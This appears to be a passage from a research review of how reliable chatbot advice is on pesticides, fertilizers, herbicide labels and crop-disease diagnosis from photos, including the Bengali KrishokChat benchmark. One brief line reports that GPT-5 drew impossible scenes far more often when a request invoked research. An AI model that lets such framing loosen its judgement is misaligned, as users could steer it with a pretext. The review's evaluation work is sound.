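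ChatGPT scored 4.8 on a question about how to identify herbicide dosage, which a model can answer well by explaining how to read a label and calibrate a sprayer. None of the 32 questions required the dose of a particular product, so the study provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT would have given the right one.

### How both studies can be right

The cassava team looked for advice that could do harm, while the rice team averaged grades over 32 questions, which is a poor way to detect a rare dangerous answer. If one of ChatGPT's rice answers had earned a 1 instead of a 4 because following it would have killed the crop, ChatGPT's average would have fallen by less than 0.1 and stayed well above the agents' average.

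The rice questions also gave ChatGPT more context. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote each of the farmers' questions to name Kano State and the irrigated rice system, details that farmers often leave out. The crop may have mattered too, because people have written far more about growing rice than cassava.

A model that gets planting dates wrong looks dangerous compared with perfect advice, but good compared with ten-word notes from busy agents. Many farmers rarely see an agent, so their realistic alternative may be a neighbour or the pesticide shop. Neither study measured how good that advice is.

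Despite their different headlines, the two papers make similar recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues advised against direct use by farmers and suggested that ChatGPT draft answers for agents to correct. Their data give this arrangement some support. ChatGPT's scores did not correlate significantly with the agents', so the questions ChatGPT got wrong were often ones the agents could answer. An agent who knows the local seed rate would notice a figure of 120 kg. But all six agents thought ChatGPT's answers were better than their own, so some might defer to it even when they themselves were right.

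### Wrong products in California and four sowing dates in South Asia

Smaller tests elsewhere found similar errors. UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*, which first appeared in a University of California rice newsletter in June 2024, describes an informal test on water-seeded rice, which growers sow into flooded fields. The writer asked ChatGPT which insecticides were registered in California for controlling armyworms in this crop, but doesn't give the model version. ChatGPT listed six, and California rice growers use only one of them, lambda-cyhalothrin. Each of the other five was not used in California, not used for armyworms, or no longer sold.

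The writer also asked how to manage weedy rice, a weed of the same species as the crop. ChatGPT suggested herbicides containing penoxsulam or propanil. Farmers spray both chemicals over growing rice because the crop survives them, and one of the extension agents in Kano listed propanil for this use. The article calls ChatGPT's answer problematic without explaining why, but the reason is probably that weedy rice generally survives these chemicals too, so a grower who took the advice would pay for a spray that didn't kill the weed. ChatGPT also told the grower to follow the label carefully, which was good advice and might have exposed the mistake, since labels list the weeds a product controls.

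The Borlaug Institute for South Asia compared crop calendars from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and a chatbot it calls Julious with standard agronomic practice. The standard sowing date was 30 March. ChatGPT suggested 1 March, DeepSeek 15 March, Gemini 1 April and Julious 15 April. The chatbots also often left out split fertilizer applications, in which a farmer applies fertilizer in several portions so that less washes away. Durgude's article on the comparison, *Can AI Teach Farmers?*, doesn't give the crop or the model versions. It is undated, but the inclusion of DeepSeek suggests 2025.

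DeepSeek's sowing date was 15 days early and Gemini's was only two days late, yet Durgude describes DeepSeek's date as the closest to standard practice and ranks it first overall. That ranking therefore deserves little weight. The spread of dates is more informative. Four chatbots gave answers up to six and a half weeks apart, and a farmer who asked only one of them would not have known that they disagreed. Asking a second chatbot is an easy way to find out that an answer is doubtful. It is less useful for confirming an answer, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

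### What GPT-4's 93% measured

In March 2024, De Clercq and colleagues cited a much more flattering figure. They wrote that language models had correctly answered 93% of exam questions for the Certified Crop Advisor certification, a United States credential for people who advise farmers. The figure comes from *GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* by Microsoft researchers Silva, Nunes and colleagues (2023), who used online quizzes that advisers take to earn credits for renewing their certificates. The researchers state that they did not use the certification exam.

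The researchers used retrieval to give GPT-4 passages from the material that advisers study for the quizzes. It scored 93% on 312 multiple-choice questions with those passages and between 79% and 84% without them, depending on how the researchers prompted it. If a spray could destroy ten times as much as it could save, a farmer needs advice that is right 91% of the time to break even, and GPT-4 passed that level only when it had the passages.

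Even the lower score probably flatters it, because a multiple-choice test rewards guessing. Suppose that each question has four options and that a model knows the answer to a share k of them and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 79% corresponds to knowing about 72% of the answers. Farmers don't get a list of four options that is certain to include the right one.

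The quiz questions also supply information that a farmer would have to work out himself. One sample question is about the growth stage at which heavy rain favours pod and stem blight, a soybean disease, so anyone answering it already knows the crop and the disease. A farmer looking at dark specks on a stem has to find out what they are, whether they are worth treating and which products he can legally buy. Some of this knowledge is local, and candidates for the actual certification must pass a separate exam on their own region as well as the international one, neither of which GPT-4 took.

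Silva and colleagues also tried 18,955 open questions from a series of books by Embrapa, Brazil's agricultural research corporation. GPT-4 got 72% right, and 84% when the prompt mentioned that the questions were about Brazilian agriculture. A language model graded the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 12-point gain from one added detail suggests that answers can be much less accurate when a farmer doesn't say where he is.

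Even with that addition, GPT-4 got a question about sorghum wrong. The question was whether farmers could use safeners, chemicals that protect a crop from a herbicide, when spraying weeds in sorghum. GPT-4 said yes and explained accurately how safeners work. But according to Embrapa, Brazil doesn't allow them in sorghum because nobody has registered them for that use, so a farmer there couldn't legally follow GPT-4's advice.

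### Later gradings

By early 2026, the best models answered general agronomy questions with few errors. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026) announced AI AgriBench, a benchmark of 416 questions based on American extension publications, with reference answers reviewed by experienced agronomists. Three language models grade the answers. Several systems scored above 95% for accuracy, according to the benchmark's technical page. Adding retrieval no longer improved accuracy significantly, whereas in 2023 it had raised GPT-4's score on the quizzes from 79% to 93%. Apparently, the newer models could already supply most of the information in the documents.

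But the benchmark leaves out most of what went wrong in Kano and California. Its first version doesn't cover product choice or decisions that depend on a farm's own data, and its designers told the model that drafted the questions to avoid references to particular regions. Questions that depend on local details are hard to grade fairly. For *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) had agronomists in Kenya and India help write 114 questions and grade several models' answers. The agronomists rated all the models very highly, with no significant differences between them. But the team found it difficult to write challenging questions with one right answer regardless of context, because the answer often depends on what grew in the field before, how much fertilizer the farmer has already used and what the farmer can afford. A test limited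 to questions with one right answer will tend to omit those on which farmers most need local advice.

Chatbots did much worse on herbicide questions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Replace the Human Touch in Agricultural Extension?*, Adjesiwor (2024) asked four chatbots how long to wait after spraying Zidua, a herbicide that persists in soil, before planting grasses grown for seed. The correct answer is 11 months if at least 15 inches of rain or irrigation has fallen, and 18 months if not. ChatGPT's answer was four months, Gemini's was at least 30 days and Copilot's was two to four weeks. A grower who followed any of these answers could have lost the new planting.

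The fourth chatbot, Norm, gave the correct intervals. Its developer, Farmers Business Network, had built it on ChatGPT's language model and was training it on agronomy content. But all four did badly when Adjesiwor asked how to kill wild oats resistant to a group of herbicides called ACCase inhibitors. Copilot's list of options included three ACCase inhibitors.

Chatbots still did poorly on herbicide questions in a test by four American weed scientists, which the Extension Foundation dates to March 2026. GROW's *Battle of the Bots* reports that the scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and the foundation's own ExtensionBot, and graded each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT came first with 60%. GROW compares that to a D-minus, which is a little harsh, because a chatbot whose answers were all "good" (2) would have scored only 67%.

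ExtensionBot scored 43% on questions about herbicide labels, and the other three chatbots scored between 19% and 33%, which puts their average answer between poor and fair. Most of these answers were incomplete rather than false. When asked whether farmers can use clethodim against grasses in alfalfa, every chatbot correctly said yes, but none told the user to read the label.

DeepSeek made a more serious error when a tester asked whether metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweed. It confidently said yes, claiming that metribuzin attacks weeds in a different way. Both herbicides actually block the same process in photosynthesis, so pigweed that survives one may survive the other, depending on how its resistance works. A farmer who followed this advice might not discover the mistake until the weeds had survived the spray and grown larger.

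Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026) reports that AI tools showed a similar weakness when Penn State Extension tested them on greenhouse cucumbers. Paid tools such as Grok 3 and premium ChatGPT generally did better than free ones, but the researchers didn't consider any of them reliable enough for choosing pesticides and application rates. Grok 3 was more than a year old when the article appeared in April 2026, so newer models may do better.

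None of these tests measures how often chatbots get a pesticide dose wrong. GROW's 24 questions covered several topics, so each label score is based on only a few answers. Finding an error rate takes much larger tests of chemical advice, such as those in Bengali. Michael Flessner, one of the weed scientists who tested the chatbots, said that "only one label – the one on the jug – matters". But several versions of the same herbicide label circulate online, some of them out of date, and the scientists suggested that a chatbot may read the wrong one. A better model might not remove this cause of error.

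## Pesticide and fertilizer answers tested in Bengali

In June 2026, three researchers at North South University in Dhaka published *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026). They asked six language models in Bengali how to treat crops, then compared the chemicals and doses in the answers with official publications from Bangladesh. Even when the researchers supplied the right passage, 4.05% to 7.00% of answers, depending on the model, contained chemical advice that the official answer didn't support. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026.

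### From 284 publications to 85,979 questions

The team collected 284 publications from 13 institutions, mostly Bangladeshi government bodies, and divided the text into 2,946 passages, each on one topic. From these passages and the publications' tables, they made four sets of questions, which they call tracks:

| Track | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 28,993 | Answer factual questions that don't involve chemicals |
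| Treatment | 11,224 | Recommend a pesticide, fertilizer or other treatment |
| Safety | 20,112 | Refuse a request or ask for a missing fact |
| Tables | 25,650 | Look up or compare values in official tables |

The benchmark is less varied than its total of 85,979 makes it look. The team had a language model reword each question many times, in six dialects and in the voices of different people. The 11,224 treatment questions come from only 1,440 original combinations of passage and topic. The team took the reference answers for the factual tracks directly from the publications, so the rewording could not introduce an invented dose.

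The researchers also gathered 1,000 real questions from farmers. They collected 300 in interviews by asking smallholders in Rajshahi and Natore districts what problem they would take to an extension officer that day. Another 483 came from public Facebook groups and 217 from a farming website. One researcher chose the passage that answered each question. An extension officer checked the passages chosen for 69 of the interview questions and agreed with every choice, but nobody repeated this check for the Facebook or website questions.

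### How the audit marks an answer

For the treatment track, the authors recorded by hand which chemicals each official answer contained. They then checked a model's answer in four steps:

1. Extract every chemical in the answer, with its dose and unit.
2. Convert the names to a standard form using a dictionary of 210 aliases, so that "urea" in English and in Bengali script count as the same chemical.
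3. Compare the result with the record for that question.
4. Mark the answer correct if the chemical, dose and unit all match, an omission if it lacks the required advice, or a hallucination if it contains chemical advice that the record doesn't support.

In one example, the official answer for blast, a fungal disease of rice, was to spray mancozeb at 2 grams per litre of water. A model recommended carbendazim at 5 grams per litre, and the audit marked this as a hallucination because neither the chemical nor the dose was in the record.

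But farmers in South Asia do use the fungicide carbendazim against blast, usually at about a gram per litre or less. The audit therefore identifies advice that one official passage doesn't support, and such advice is not always false. In this answer, the dose looks like a worse mistake than the choice of chemical.

### Answers from memory and with the source supplied

The team tested each model twice, first with only the question and then with the passage containing the answer. The table gives the percentage of treatment answers that the audit marked as correct or as hallucinations ("unsupported"); the rest were omissions.

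| Model | Correct, from memory | Unsupported, from memory | Correct, with passage | Unsupported, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.64 | 15.90 | 51.73 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.73 | 9.83 | 54.05 | 4.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.92 | 9.47 | 49.79 | 7.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.29 | 2.02 | 41.33 | 4.62 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.43 | 1.73 | 30.64 | 5.49 |
| KrishokChat-4B | 35.55 | 8.96 | 34.97 | 6.07 |

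Gemini-2.5-FL is apparently Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model from 2025. KrishokChat-4B is the team's own model, and the others are open-weight models that anyone can download.

No model answered half of the questions correctly from memory. Qwen and LLaMA gave few unsupported answers, mainly because they rarely gave a usable recommendation. Giving the models the passage raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 28 percentage points for every model except the team's own.

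The passage made Gemini's recommendations much safer to follow. If a farmer ignores omissions and follows everything else, the advice is right 73% of the time when Gemini answers from memory and 91% when it has the passage. Even with the passage, she would only break even on a spray that could lose her ten times as much if the advice is wrong as it could gain her if the advice is right. This calculation is rough because it treats every unsupported answer as ruinous and every omission as harmless, and neither is always true.

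### Why errors survive the right passage

Error rates of 4.05% to 7.00% represent only 14 to 21 answers per model. GPT-OSS had the highest rate, but its percentages are consistent with a sample of 243 questions, while the other models' are consistent with 346. With so few errors, Gemma's true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 7% and GPT-OSS's from 4% to 11%. The results are good evidence that errors persist, but not that one model makes fewer than another.

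Reza and colleagues don't establish what caused these errors. One likely cause is that a model's training still influences its answer when it is given a passage. If its training text often paired blast with carbendazim, the model may recommend carbendazim even when the passage recommends mancozeb.

Another cause is that cautious models gave more recommendations when they had the passage. Qwen's unsupported answers rose from 7 to 16, but its correct answers rose from 46 to 143, so its recommendations became slightly more reliable overall. LLaMA's became less reliable, with unsupported answers rising from 6 to 19 and correct ones from 43 to 106.

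Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct, because the audit could mark a correct answer as unsupported if the model used a brand name missing from the dictionary. The dictionary had 210 aliases, while *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026), a later study built largely from the same text, counted 2,729 names of chemicals and pesticides.

### Does exact matching overstate the errors?

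To find out how much the strict marking mattered, the team also calculated a looser score that ignores doses and compares only chemical names. This score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the chemicals in an answer that are in the record) with recall (the share of the chemicals in the record that are in the answer).

Exact matching exaggerates some failures. After the team trained its own model for a second round, the model's correct answers from memory fell from 123 out of 346 to zero, but its F1 for chemicals barely changed, from 0.387 to 0.409. The model still named the right chemicals about as often, but no longer in a form that matched the record. The team attributes the drop mainly to formatting.

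But the looser score would give full marks to an answer that named the right herbicide at ten times the right dose. The team's separate dose check wouldn't catch the error, because it accepts any number with a farming unit. Reza and colleagues kept the exact match as their main score because the dose and unit matter for safety.

The looser score also reveals chemicals that the hallucination rate seems to miss. With the passage supplied, Gemini's average recall was 80% and its average precision only 60%. For precision to be that far below recall, at least a fifth of the answers must have contained a chemical that wasn't in the record. The audit marked only 4.91% as hallucinations, so it apparently passes many answers that add an extra chemical to the right one. Some of the extras may be treatments for a different pest in the same passage. A farmer who mixes everything on the list, as Wu did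 with his sesame, would still spray them.

The share of correct answers may also overstate how often the models are right on questions that require a dose. The team's check found a dose in only 39.7% of the answers Gemma gave with the passage, yet the audit marked 54.05% as correct. Most of the difference is probably because a third of the treatment track's official answers involve no chemical and so need no dose.

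### What fine-tuning gained and lost

The team made KrishokChat-4B by fine-tuning (further training on examples from one subject) a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B. The general knowledge scores measure how closely a model's wording overlapped with the reference answers. Answering from memory, KrishokChat-4B scored 0.314, while the best of the other models scored 0.165. Gemini scored 0.281 even with the passage.

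Some of this gain probably comes from style. The reference answers are extracts from official publications, and fine-tuning taught the model to write like them. A correct answer in different words gets a low overlap score. Gemini's answers from memory scored 0.104 for overlap, yet GPT-4o-mini, which the team used as a judge, rated them 4.96 out of 5 for helpfulness. The team didn't compare the judge's ratings with a person's, so it is hard to know which number to believe.

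Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to ignore documents. Every other model answered treatment questions better when given the passage, but this one did not, and giving it the table did not improve its answers to table questions. Developers who add retrieval to a fine-tuned model should check that the model still uses the retrieved documents.

The most worrying result came from the safety track, which included 51 requests that called for a refusal and 272 that called for a clarifying question. GPT-OSS responded properly to 24% of the 323 requests, Gemini to 20%, Gemma-4-26B to 19%, Qwen to 6.5% and LLaMA to 2.8%. The fine-tuned model refused one request and never asked for a missing fact.

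The fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B may have learned to always give an answer, because every example in its training data came with one. Reza and colleagues describe this as a loss of refusals, but they report no safety score for the model before fine-tuning. Their evidence for a loss is that other models did better, but the original model might already have done poorly.

The other models scored low partly because the standard was strict. If a farmer wrote that his rice had a pest and asked which pesticide to use, the model was supposed to refuse until someone had identified the pest. An answer explaining the options for several common pests would fail, though it might be useful. The track also includes requests about loans and livestock, which are outside the system's scope but not necessarily dangerous to answer.

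The team already had thousands of examples of refusals and clarifying questions in its safety track, so an obvious next experiment would be to add them to the training data. Another approach is to put the checks outside the model. The group's later system, *KrishokTech*, deletes doses that its sources don't support, and it caught 114 of 118 errors the team had deliberately inserted.

### Tables and farmers' own words

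Official fertilizer and pesticide advice often comes in tables. In one example, the table gave a urea rate of 150 kg per hectare, but a model read the wrong row and answered 120 kg. When the team supplied the table, GPT-OSS did best, with 44.78% of its answers matching exactly, compared with 34.63% for Gemini and 2.09% for the fine-tuned model. Without the table, no model in the main comparison exceeded 2.4%.

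Exact matching is probably too strict here as well. Gemma-4-26B matched only 5.07% of the answers but scored 27.78% on word overlap, which suggests it often gave the right value inside a longer sentence. Still, even the best model, when given the table, failed to match the reference on more than half of the questions.

Another weakness of fine-tuning appeared when the models answered 350 of the farmers' own questions from memory. The fine-tuned model's overlap score was 0.117, far below its 0.314 on the general track, and the team's check flagged unsupported numbers in 41% of its answers, the highest rate of any model. Gemini scored 0.220, about double its result on the general track. Farmers' wording therefore hurt the fine-tuned model, which had learned to sound like the official publications, but not every model. GPT-OSS scored 0.0002, which looks more like a technical fault than a measure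 of its knowledge.

In a working service, software also has to find the right passage, and farmers' wording makes this difficult. One farmer asked about chickpea plants with yellow, drooping leaves, but the passage he needed was about "wilt disease". In their retrieval study, Reza and colleagues measured how often a search put the right passage in the top ten results. For farmers' colloquial questions, a keyword search succeeded 52.3% of the time and a search by meaning only 9.3%. The search by meaning succeeded 97% of the time on formal questions about chemical safety, which use the same terms as the publications.

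The results with the passage supplied are therefore a best case. If a search finds the right passage for only half of farmers' questions, the service gets roughly half the benefit. The passage may also be out of date, since the publications in the retrieval study range from 1999 to 2024. A model would score as correct in the audit for repeating advice to use a product that authorities have since withdrawn, and might score as wrong for recommending the replacement.

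### When a question is worth more than an answer

The safety track also specifies which missing fact a model should ask for first. Reza and colleagues ranked six facts by how well they help tell one diagnosis from another:

| Missing fact | Score |
|---|---|
| Crop | 0.91 |
| Symptom | 0.84 |
| Onset (sudden, gradual or seasonal) | 0.62 |
| Severity | 0.45 |
| Growth stage | 0.38 |
| Chemicals already applied | 0.31 |

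They define the score as the variance, across diagnoses, of the probability of the fact given the diagnosis. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so they must have rescaled the results without explaining how. The ranking seems sensible for diagnosing a disease but can be badly wrong for other decisions. Someone planting grass after using Zidua, the persistent herbicide in Adjesiwor's test, most needs a chatbot to ask what he has already sprayed, but that fact ranks last.

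The team based the ranking on the expected value of information, an idea from decision theory. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied it to clarifying questions on technical help forums, reasoning that a good question is one whose likely answer will be useful. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a fuller version that includes the cost of a mistake. Let b(s) be the probability the model assigns to each possible situation s, and U(s, a) the result of action a in that situation. The best the model can expect without asking is

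V(b) = max over a of Σ b(s) U(s, a)

A question q has possible answers y, each with probability P(y), and each would change the model's beliefs from b to b_y. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The model should ask if this value exceeds the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.

Suppose a farmer asks what to spray on the grass in his field but doesn't name the crop. Based on his location, the model assigns an 80% chance to soybean and a 20% chance to rice. The right herbicide would save yield worth 100, and the wrong one would destroy a crop worth 1,000.

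| Advice | If soybean | If rice | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haloxyfop (safe for soybean) | +100 | −1,000 | −120 |
| Bispyribac (safe for rice) | −1,000 | +100 | −780 |
| Don't spray yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model doesn't ask which crop the farmer is growing, its best advice is not to spray yet, which gains nothing. If it asks, it can recommend the right herbicide for either crop, for a gain of 100, and the farmer only has to type one word. If the model would otherwise recommend haloxyfop because soybean is more likely, asking improves the average result by 220.

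Asking the question is useful even when the model is fairly sure. When the model is 95% confident that the crop is soybean, recommending haloxyfop gains 45 on average, and asking first adds another 55. At 99% confidence, asking still adds 11. If answering the question reduces the farmer's gain by 1, the model should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure. A 95% confidence threshold for answering without asking would therefore be much too low for herbicides.

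Asking the farmer a question doesn't help if no answer would change the advice. For example, if the product and dose would be the same for short and tall grass, the model has no reason to ask about height.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. None of the comparisons involved farming. The method also depends on the model's own probabilities, so a model that was wrongly 99.99% sure of soybean would not ask.

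Better reasoning may not solve this. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as they reasoned more. They also found that asking matters less when a user can easily correct the result afterwards. A farmer can correct a chatbot before he sprays, but only if he notices that its answer is for the wrong crop.

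### No comparable test of the newest models

No published test appears to cover pesticide or fertilizer advice from the leading models of late 2026. *AgroGround* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but on crop images. According to the Extension Foundation, the first AI AgriBench leaderboard compared 27 chatbots without scoring hallucinations.

The newest models would probably beat the six in the Bengali test, especially at reading tables, but nobody has measured by how much. Developers also can't assume that an upgrade improves every answer. The Extension Foundation describes an experiment in which researchers asked three OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether 5 acres was enough land for a cow and her calf. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8% across the models, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave essentially opposite answers. Even a single version can give different answers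 to the same question, as the weed scientists in GROW's test often found. A useful test of the newest models would therefore repeat each dosage question several times, and do so again after every update.

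## Diagnosing crop disease from photographs

Advice about doses only helps if the farmer is treating the right disease. Many chatbots now accept photographs, so a farmer can send a picture of a plant and ask what is wrong with it. In tests, strong models from 2025 and 2026 named the problem in a photograph correctly only about 30% of the time when they weren't given a list of possible answers. They did much better with a list.

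### A wrong diagnosis costs twice

A farmer who treats the wrong disease pays for a product that doesn't work while the real disease spreads. Suppose a disease would destroy tomatoes worth 300, and a spray costing 20 would stop it. With the right diagnosis, she spends 20. With the wrong one, she spends 20 on the wrong product, sees ten days later that the spots are still spreading, and spends another 20 on the right product, which by then saves only half the crop. The mistake costs her an extra 170, of which 150 is lost crop and 20 is wasted spray.

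Some wrong treatments even worsen the disease. *LeafNet* (Nguyen Quoc, Dao and Quach, 2026) notes that early rice blast and brown spot leave similar brown-black marks on leaves. Brown spot is worst on poor soils, so part of the remedy is fertilizer. But blast is worst in rice that has had too much nitrogen, so a farmer who mistakes it for brown spot and spreads urea will make it worse.

A model can also tell a farmer that a sick plant is healthy. In *Thinking Like a Botanist*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) call this "false reassurance" and consider it the most consequential error in plant disease work. A farmer who thinks the plant is healthy has no reason to check it again, as they would after using the wrong spray.

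### Why photographs mislead

Different problems can produce the same symptoms. Ghose, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Behavior in Multimodal LLMs Across Agricultural Image Interpretation and Generation Tasks*, note that leaves can turn yellow from a nutrient shortage, drought or disease. An agronomist in the field would check which leaves are yellow. A nitrogen shortage usually shows on the oldest leaves first, because the plant moves its nitrogen to new growth. A close-up of one leaf doesn't show whether the older or newer leaves yellowed first.

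Diseases are hardest to tell apart early, when treatment would do the most good. The first spots are small, and Nguyen Quoc and colleagues explain that many image classifiers shrink each picture to about 224 pixels a side, which can erase the details that identify an early infection.

High accuracy on tidy photographs is also a poor guide to accuracy in the field. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) describes a 2016 classifier that reached 99.35% accuracy on a collection of 54,306 leaf photographs but only about 31% on pictures from other sources. The collection showed single leaves on plain backgrounds in even light. Field photographs have cluttered backgrounds and overlapping leaves, which *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) gives as reasons for the drop in accuracy.

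### Diseased tomato leaves called healthy

Ghose and colleagues asked four small open-weight models to sort photographs of tomato leaves into healthy and diseased. All the diseased leaves had bacterial spot. The researchers tested each model first with no examples, then with one example photograph of each kind.

| Model | Correct, no examples | Correct, one example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.2% | 86.8% |
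| LLaVA | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (7B) | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| MiniCPM-V (8B) | 63.0% | 68.3% |

The models called some diseased leaves healthy and some healthy leaves diseased, which could lead a farmer to spray unnecessarily. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for each error, and a reader can't work one out from its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If all the F1 scores describe the same class of leaf, Gemma's score with examples implies that this class made up at most 35% of the photographs, while Qwen's score without examples implies at least 43%.

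The same models also did poorly on a much easier task. The researchers showed them 100 greenhouse photographs, half of which contained strawberries, and asked whether each showed any fruit. MiniCPM did best, with 77%. Qwen scored 55%, mostly because it answered "no" when fruit was plainly visible.

In the paper, GPT-5 agreed to draw biologically impossible scenes, such as a disease-free strawberry covered in mildew, 91% of the time when the request mentioned research and 64% of the time when it didn't. These rates don't measure how well GPT-5 diagnoses disease.

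Larger models are much better at spotting disease, but still have trouble identifying it. Nguyen Quoc and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy exceeded 90% for telling healthy leaves from diseased ones, but stayed below 65% for identifying the pathogen or the species. A farmer who sends a photograph usually already knows that something is wrong, so the second figure matters more.

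### Tests built from growers' own questions

Ask Extension is an American online service where extension staff and trained volunteers answer the public's questions, which often include photographs. Researchers have built two benchmarks from its archive.

*AgMMU* (Gauba, Pi and colleagues, 2025) drew 5,460 questions, in multiple-choice and open form, from 116,231 conversations. GPT-4o averaged 85% on the multiple-choice questions and 18% on the open ones. The two formats are scored differently, so the gap is not exact, but farmers ask open questions. Human reviewers attributed 56.5% of 150 wrong answers from the models to missing knowledge and 18.5% to misreading the picture.

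Gauba and colleagues removed conversations in which the expert seemed unsure or referred the user elsewhere, such as to a laboratory. This made the answers easier to grade, but it also removed the cases in which a careful adviser wouldn't have committed to a diagnosis. The benchmark therefore can't credit a model for recognizing that a photograph isn't enough.

The second benchmark, *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025), includes that kind of judgement. It tested 22 models on identifying plants, pests and diseases from users' questions and photographs. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 43.9%. Adding the location and date improved its score by only 1.6 percentage points, although experts use both to rule out diseases. It apparently did better on separate questions about managing a problem, where other language models graded the accuracy of its advice at 3.24 out of 4.

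Dongre and colleagues also gave models unfinished conversations and had them decide whether to answer or ask for a missing fact. GPT-4o made the right decision 63% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58% and Qwen 72B 31%. Prompting them to reason first raised GPT-4o to 65.5% and Claude to 62.4%. A simple statistical classifier trained on such conversations scored 70%. It reached 89% when the researchers also told it which facts were known and which were missing, so the hard part is noticing what is missing. The overall scores don't show whether the models tended to answer too soon or ask too often.

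All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and most of the questions came from American gardeners and small growers. Sakib and colleagues ran a newer test on 18 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest. They first had botanists examine 600 plant photographs and write down the questions they would ask. When symptoms were mild, the botanists compared similar diseases and asked clarifying questions. When damage was severe, they moved on to treatment. Leading models through questions like these made their diagnoses more accurate and reduced hallucinations. But the benchmark supplied the questions, so the result doesn't show that a model would ask them unprompted.

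### One tomato leaf, two diseases

Suppose a farmer photographs a tomato leaf with a dozen small brown spots, some with yellow around them. Ghose and colleagues use two diseases that fit this description, bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot, to illustrate how models go wrong. They need different treatments:

| | Septoria leaf spot | Bacterial spot |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fungus | Bacteria |
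| Usual treatment | A fungicide such as chlorothalonil | Copper, often mixed with mancozeb |
| Effect of the other treatment | Copper gives some control | Chlorothalonil doesn't kill bacteria |
| Tiny black specks inside the spots | Usually, once the spots mature | No |

The specks are where the fungus makes its spores. They are easy to see through a hand lens but probably won't show up in a phone photo taken at arm's length. A chatbot that receives this photograph should ask the farmer to look for black specks in the middle of the spots, or to send a sharp close-up, because the treatment depends on whether the specks are there.

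Specks show that the disease is Septoria rather than the other one, but not finding them is weaker evidence against it. Suppose the two diseases are equally likely and specks are visible in 80% of Septoria cases. If the farmer finds none, the chance of Septoria is still 17% (0.2 / 1.2). He can seal a leaf in a plastic bag with damp paper for a day or two, which often brings the specks out. If he has to spray before then, copper is the better choice because it has some effect on both diseases. He also has to check what he can legally buy, since the European Union, for example, has banned both chlorothalonil and mancozeb.

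Models can already describe signs like this. *SAGE* (2026) includes the reasoning of a Claude model that correctly identified frogeye leaf spot on soybean. The model described round spots with grey or tan centres and reddish-brown edges, and ruled out Septoria brown spot because that disease causes irregular dark marks with yellowing. Farmers could check those features themselves if the chatbot included them in its answer.

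### When no expert can visit

These benchmarks show that a model's accuracy depends heavily on the information it gets besides the photograph. Like the cassava and rice tests, they don't compare models with the farmer's own guess or the pesticide seller's.

*Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (Ranario and Earles, 2025) tested models on 26 collections of crop images. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 62% accuracy when it could choose from a list of answers, but neither it nor GPT-5 exceeded 30% without a list. Separate classifiers trained for each collection scored above 95%, but only on photographs from that collection. Ranario and Earles concluded that general models could assist with diagnosis but shouldn't work alone.

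Later work suggests that the models detect more in a photograph than their answers show. *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (Ranario, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 4 31B named the disease correctly in 29.7% of cases, while a simple classifier using only the model's internal representation of each image reached an F1 score of 0.68 on diseases. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the classifier had learned from labelled examples and had a fixed set of answers. But they fit with the finding in AgMMU that missing knowledge causes more errors than poor perception.

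If so, reference material should help, and it did when the SAGE team gave a Claude Sonnet model written symptom notes and up to eight labelled photographs to compare with each new one. The model's accuracy rose from 31% to 49% on soybean, which had 25 possible diseases, and from 52% to 76% on tomato, which had 20. Each photograph cost about $0.21 to diagnose, which is cheap for an extension officer but could be expensive for a free service with millions of users.

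In *MACE*, Roy, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 descriptions of past cases with known diagnoses, then tested it on photographs of ten crops. Some photographs came from the same collections as the past cases. Others came from collections the model had no cases from, which makes them closer to what a farmer would send.

| Task | Model and date of test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name the disease without a list | Gemma 4 31B, September 2026 | 30% |
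| Choose from a list, 26 image collections | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 | 62% |
| Choose from a list with symptom notes, new collections | Claude Sonnet 5.5, November 2026 | 51% |
| The same, with past cases added | Claude Sonnet 5.5, November 2026 | 57% |
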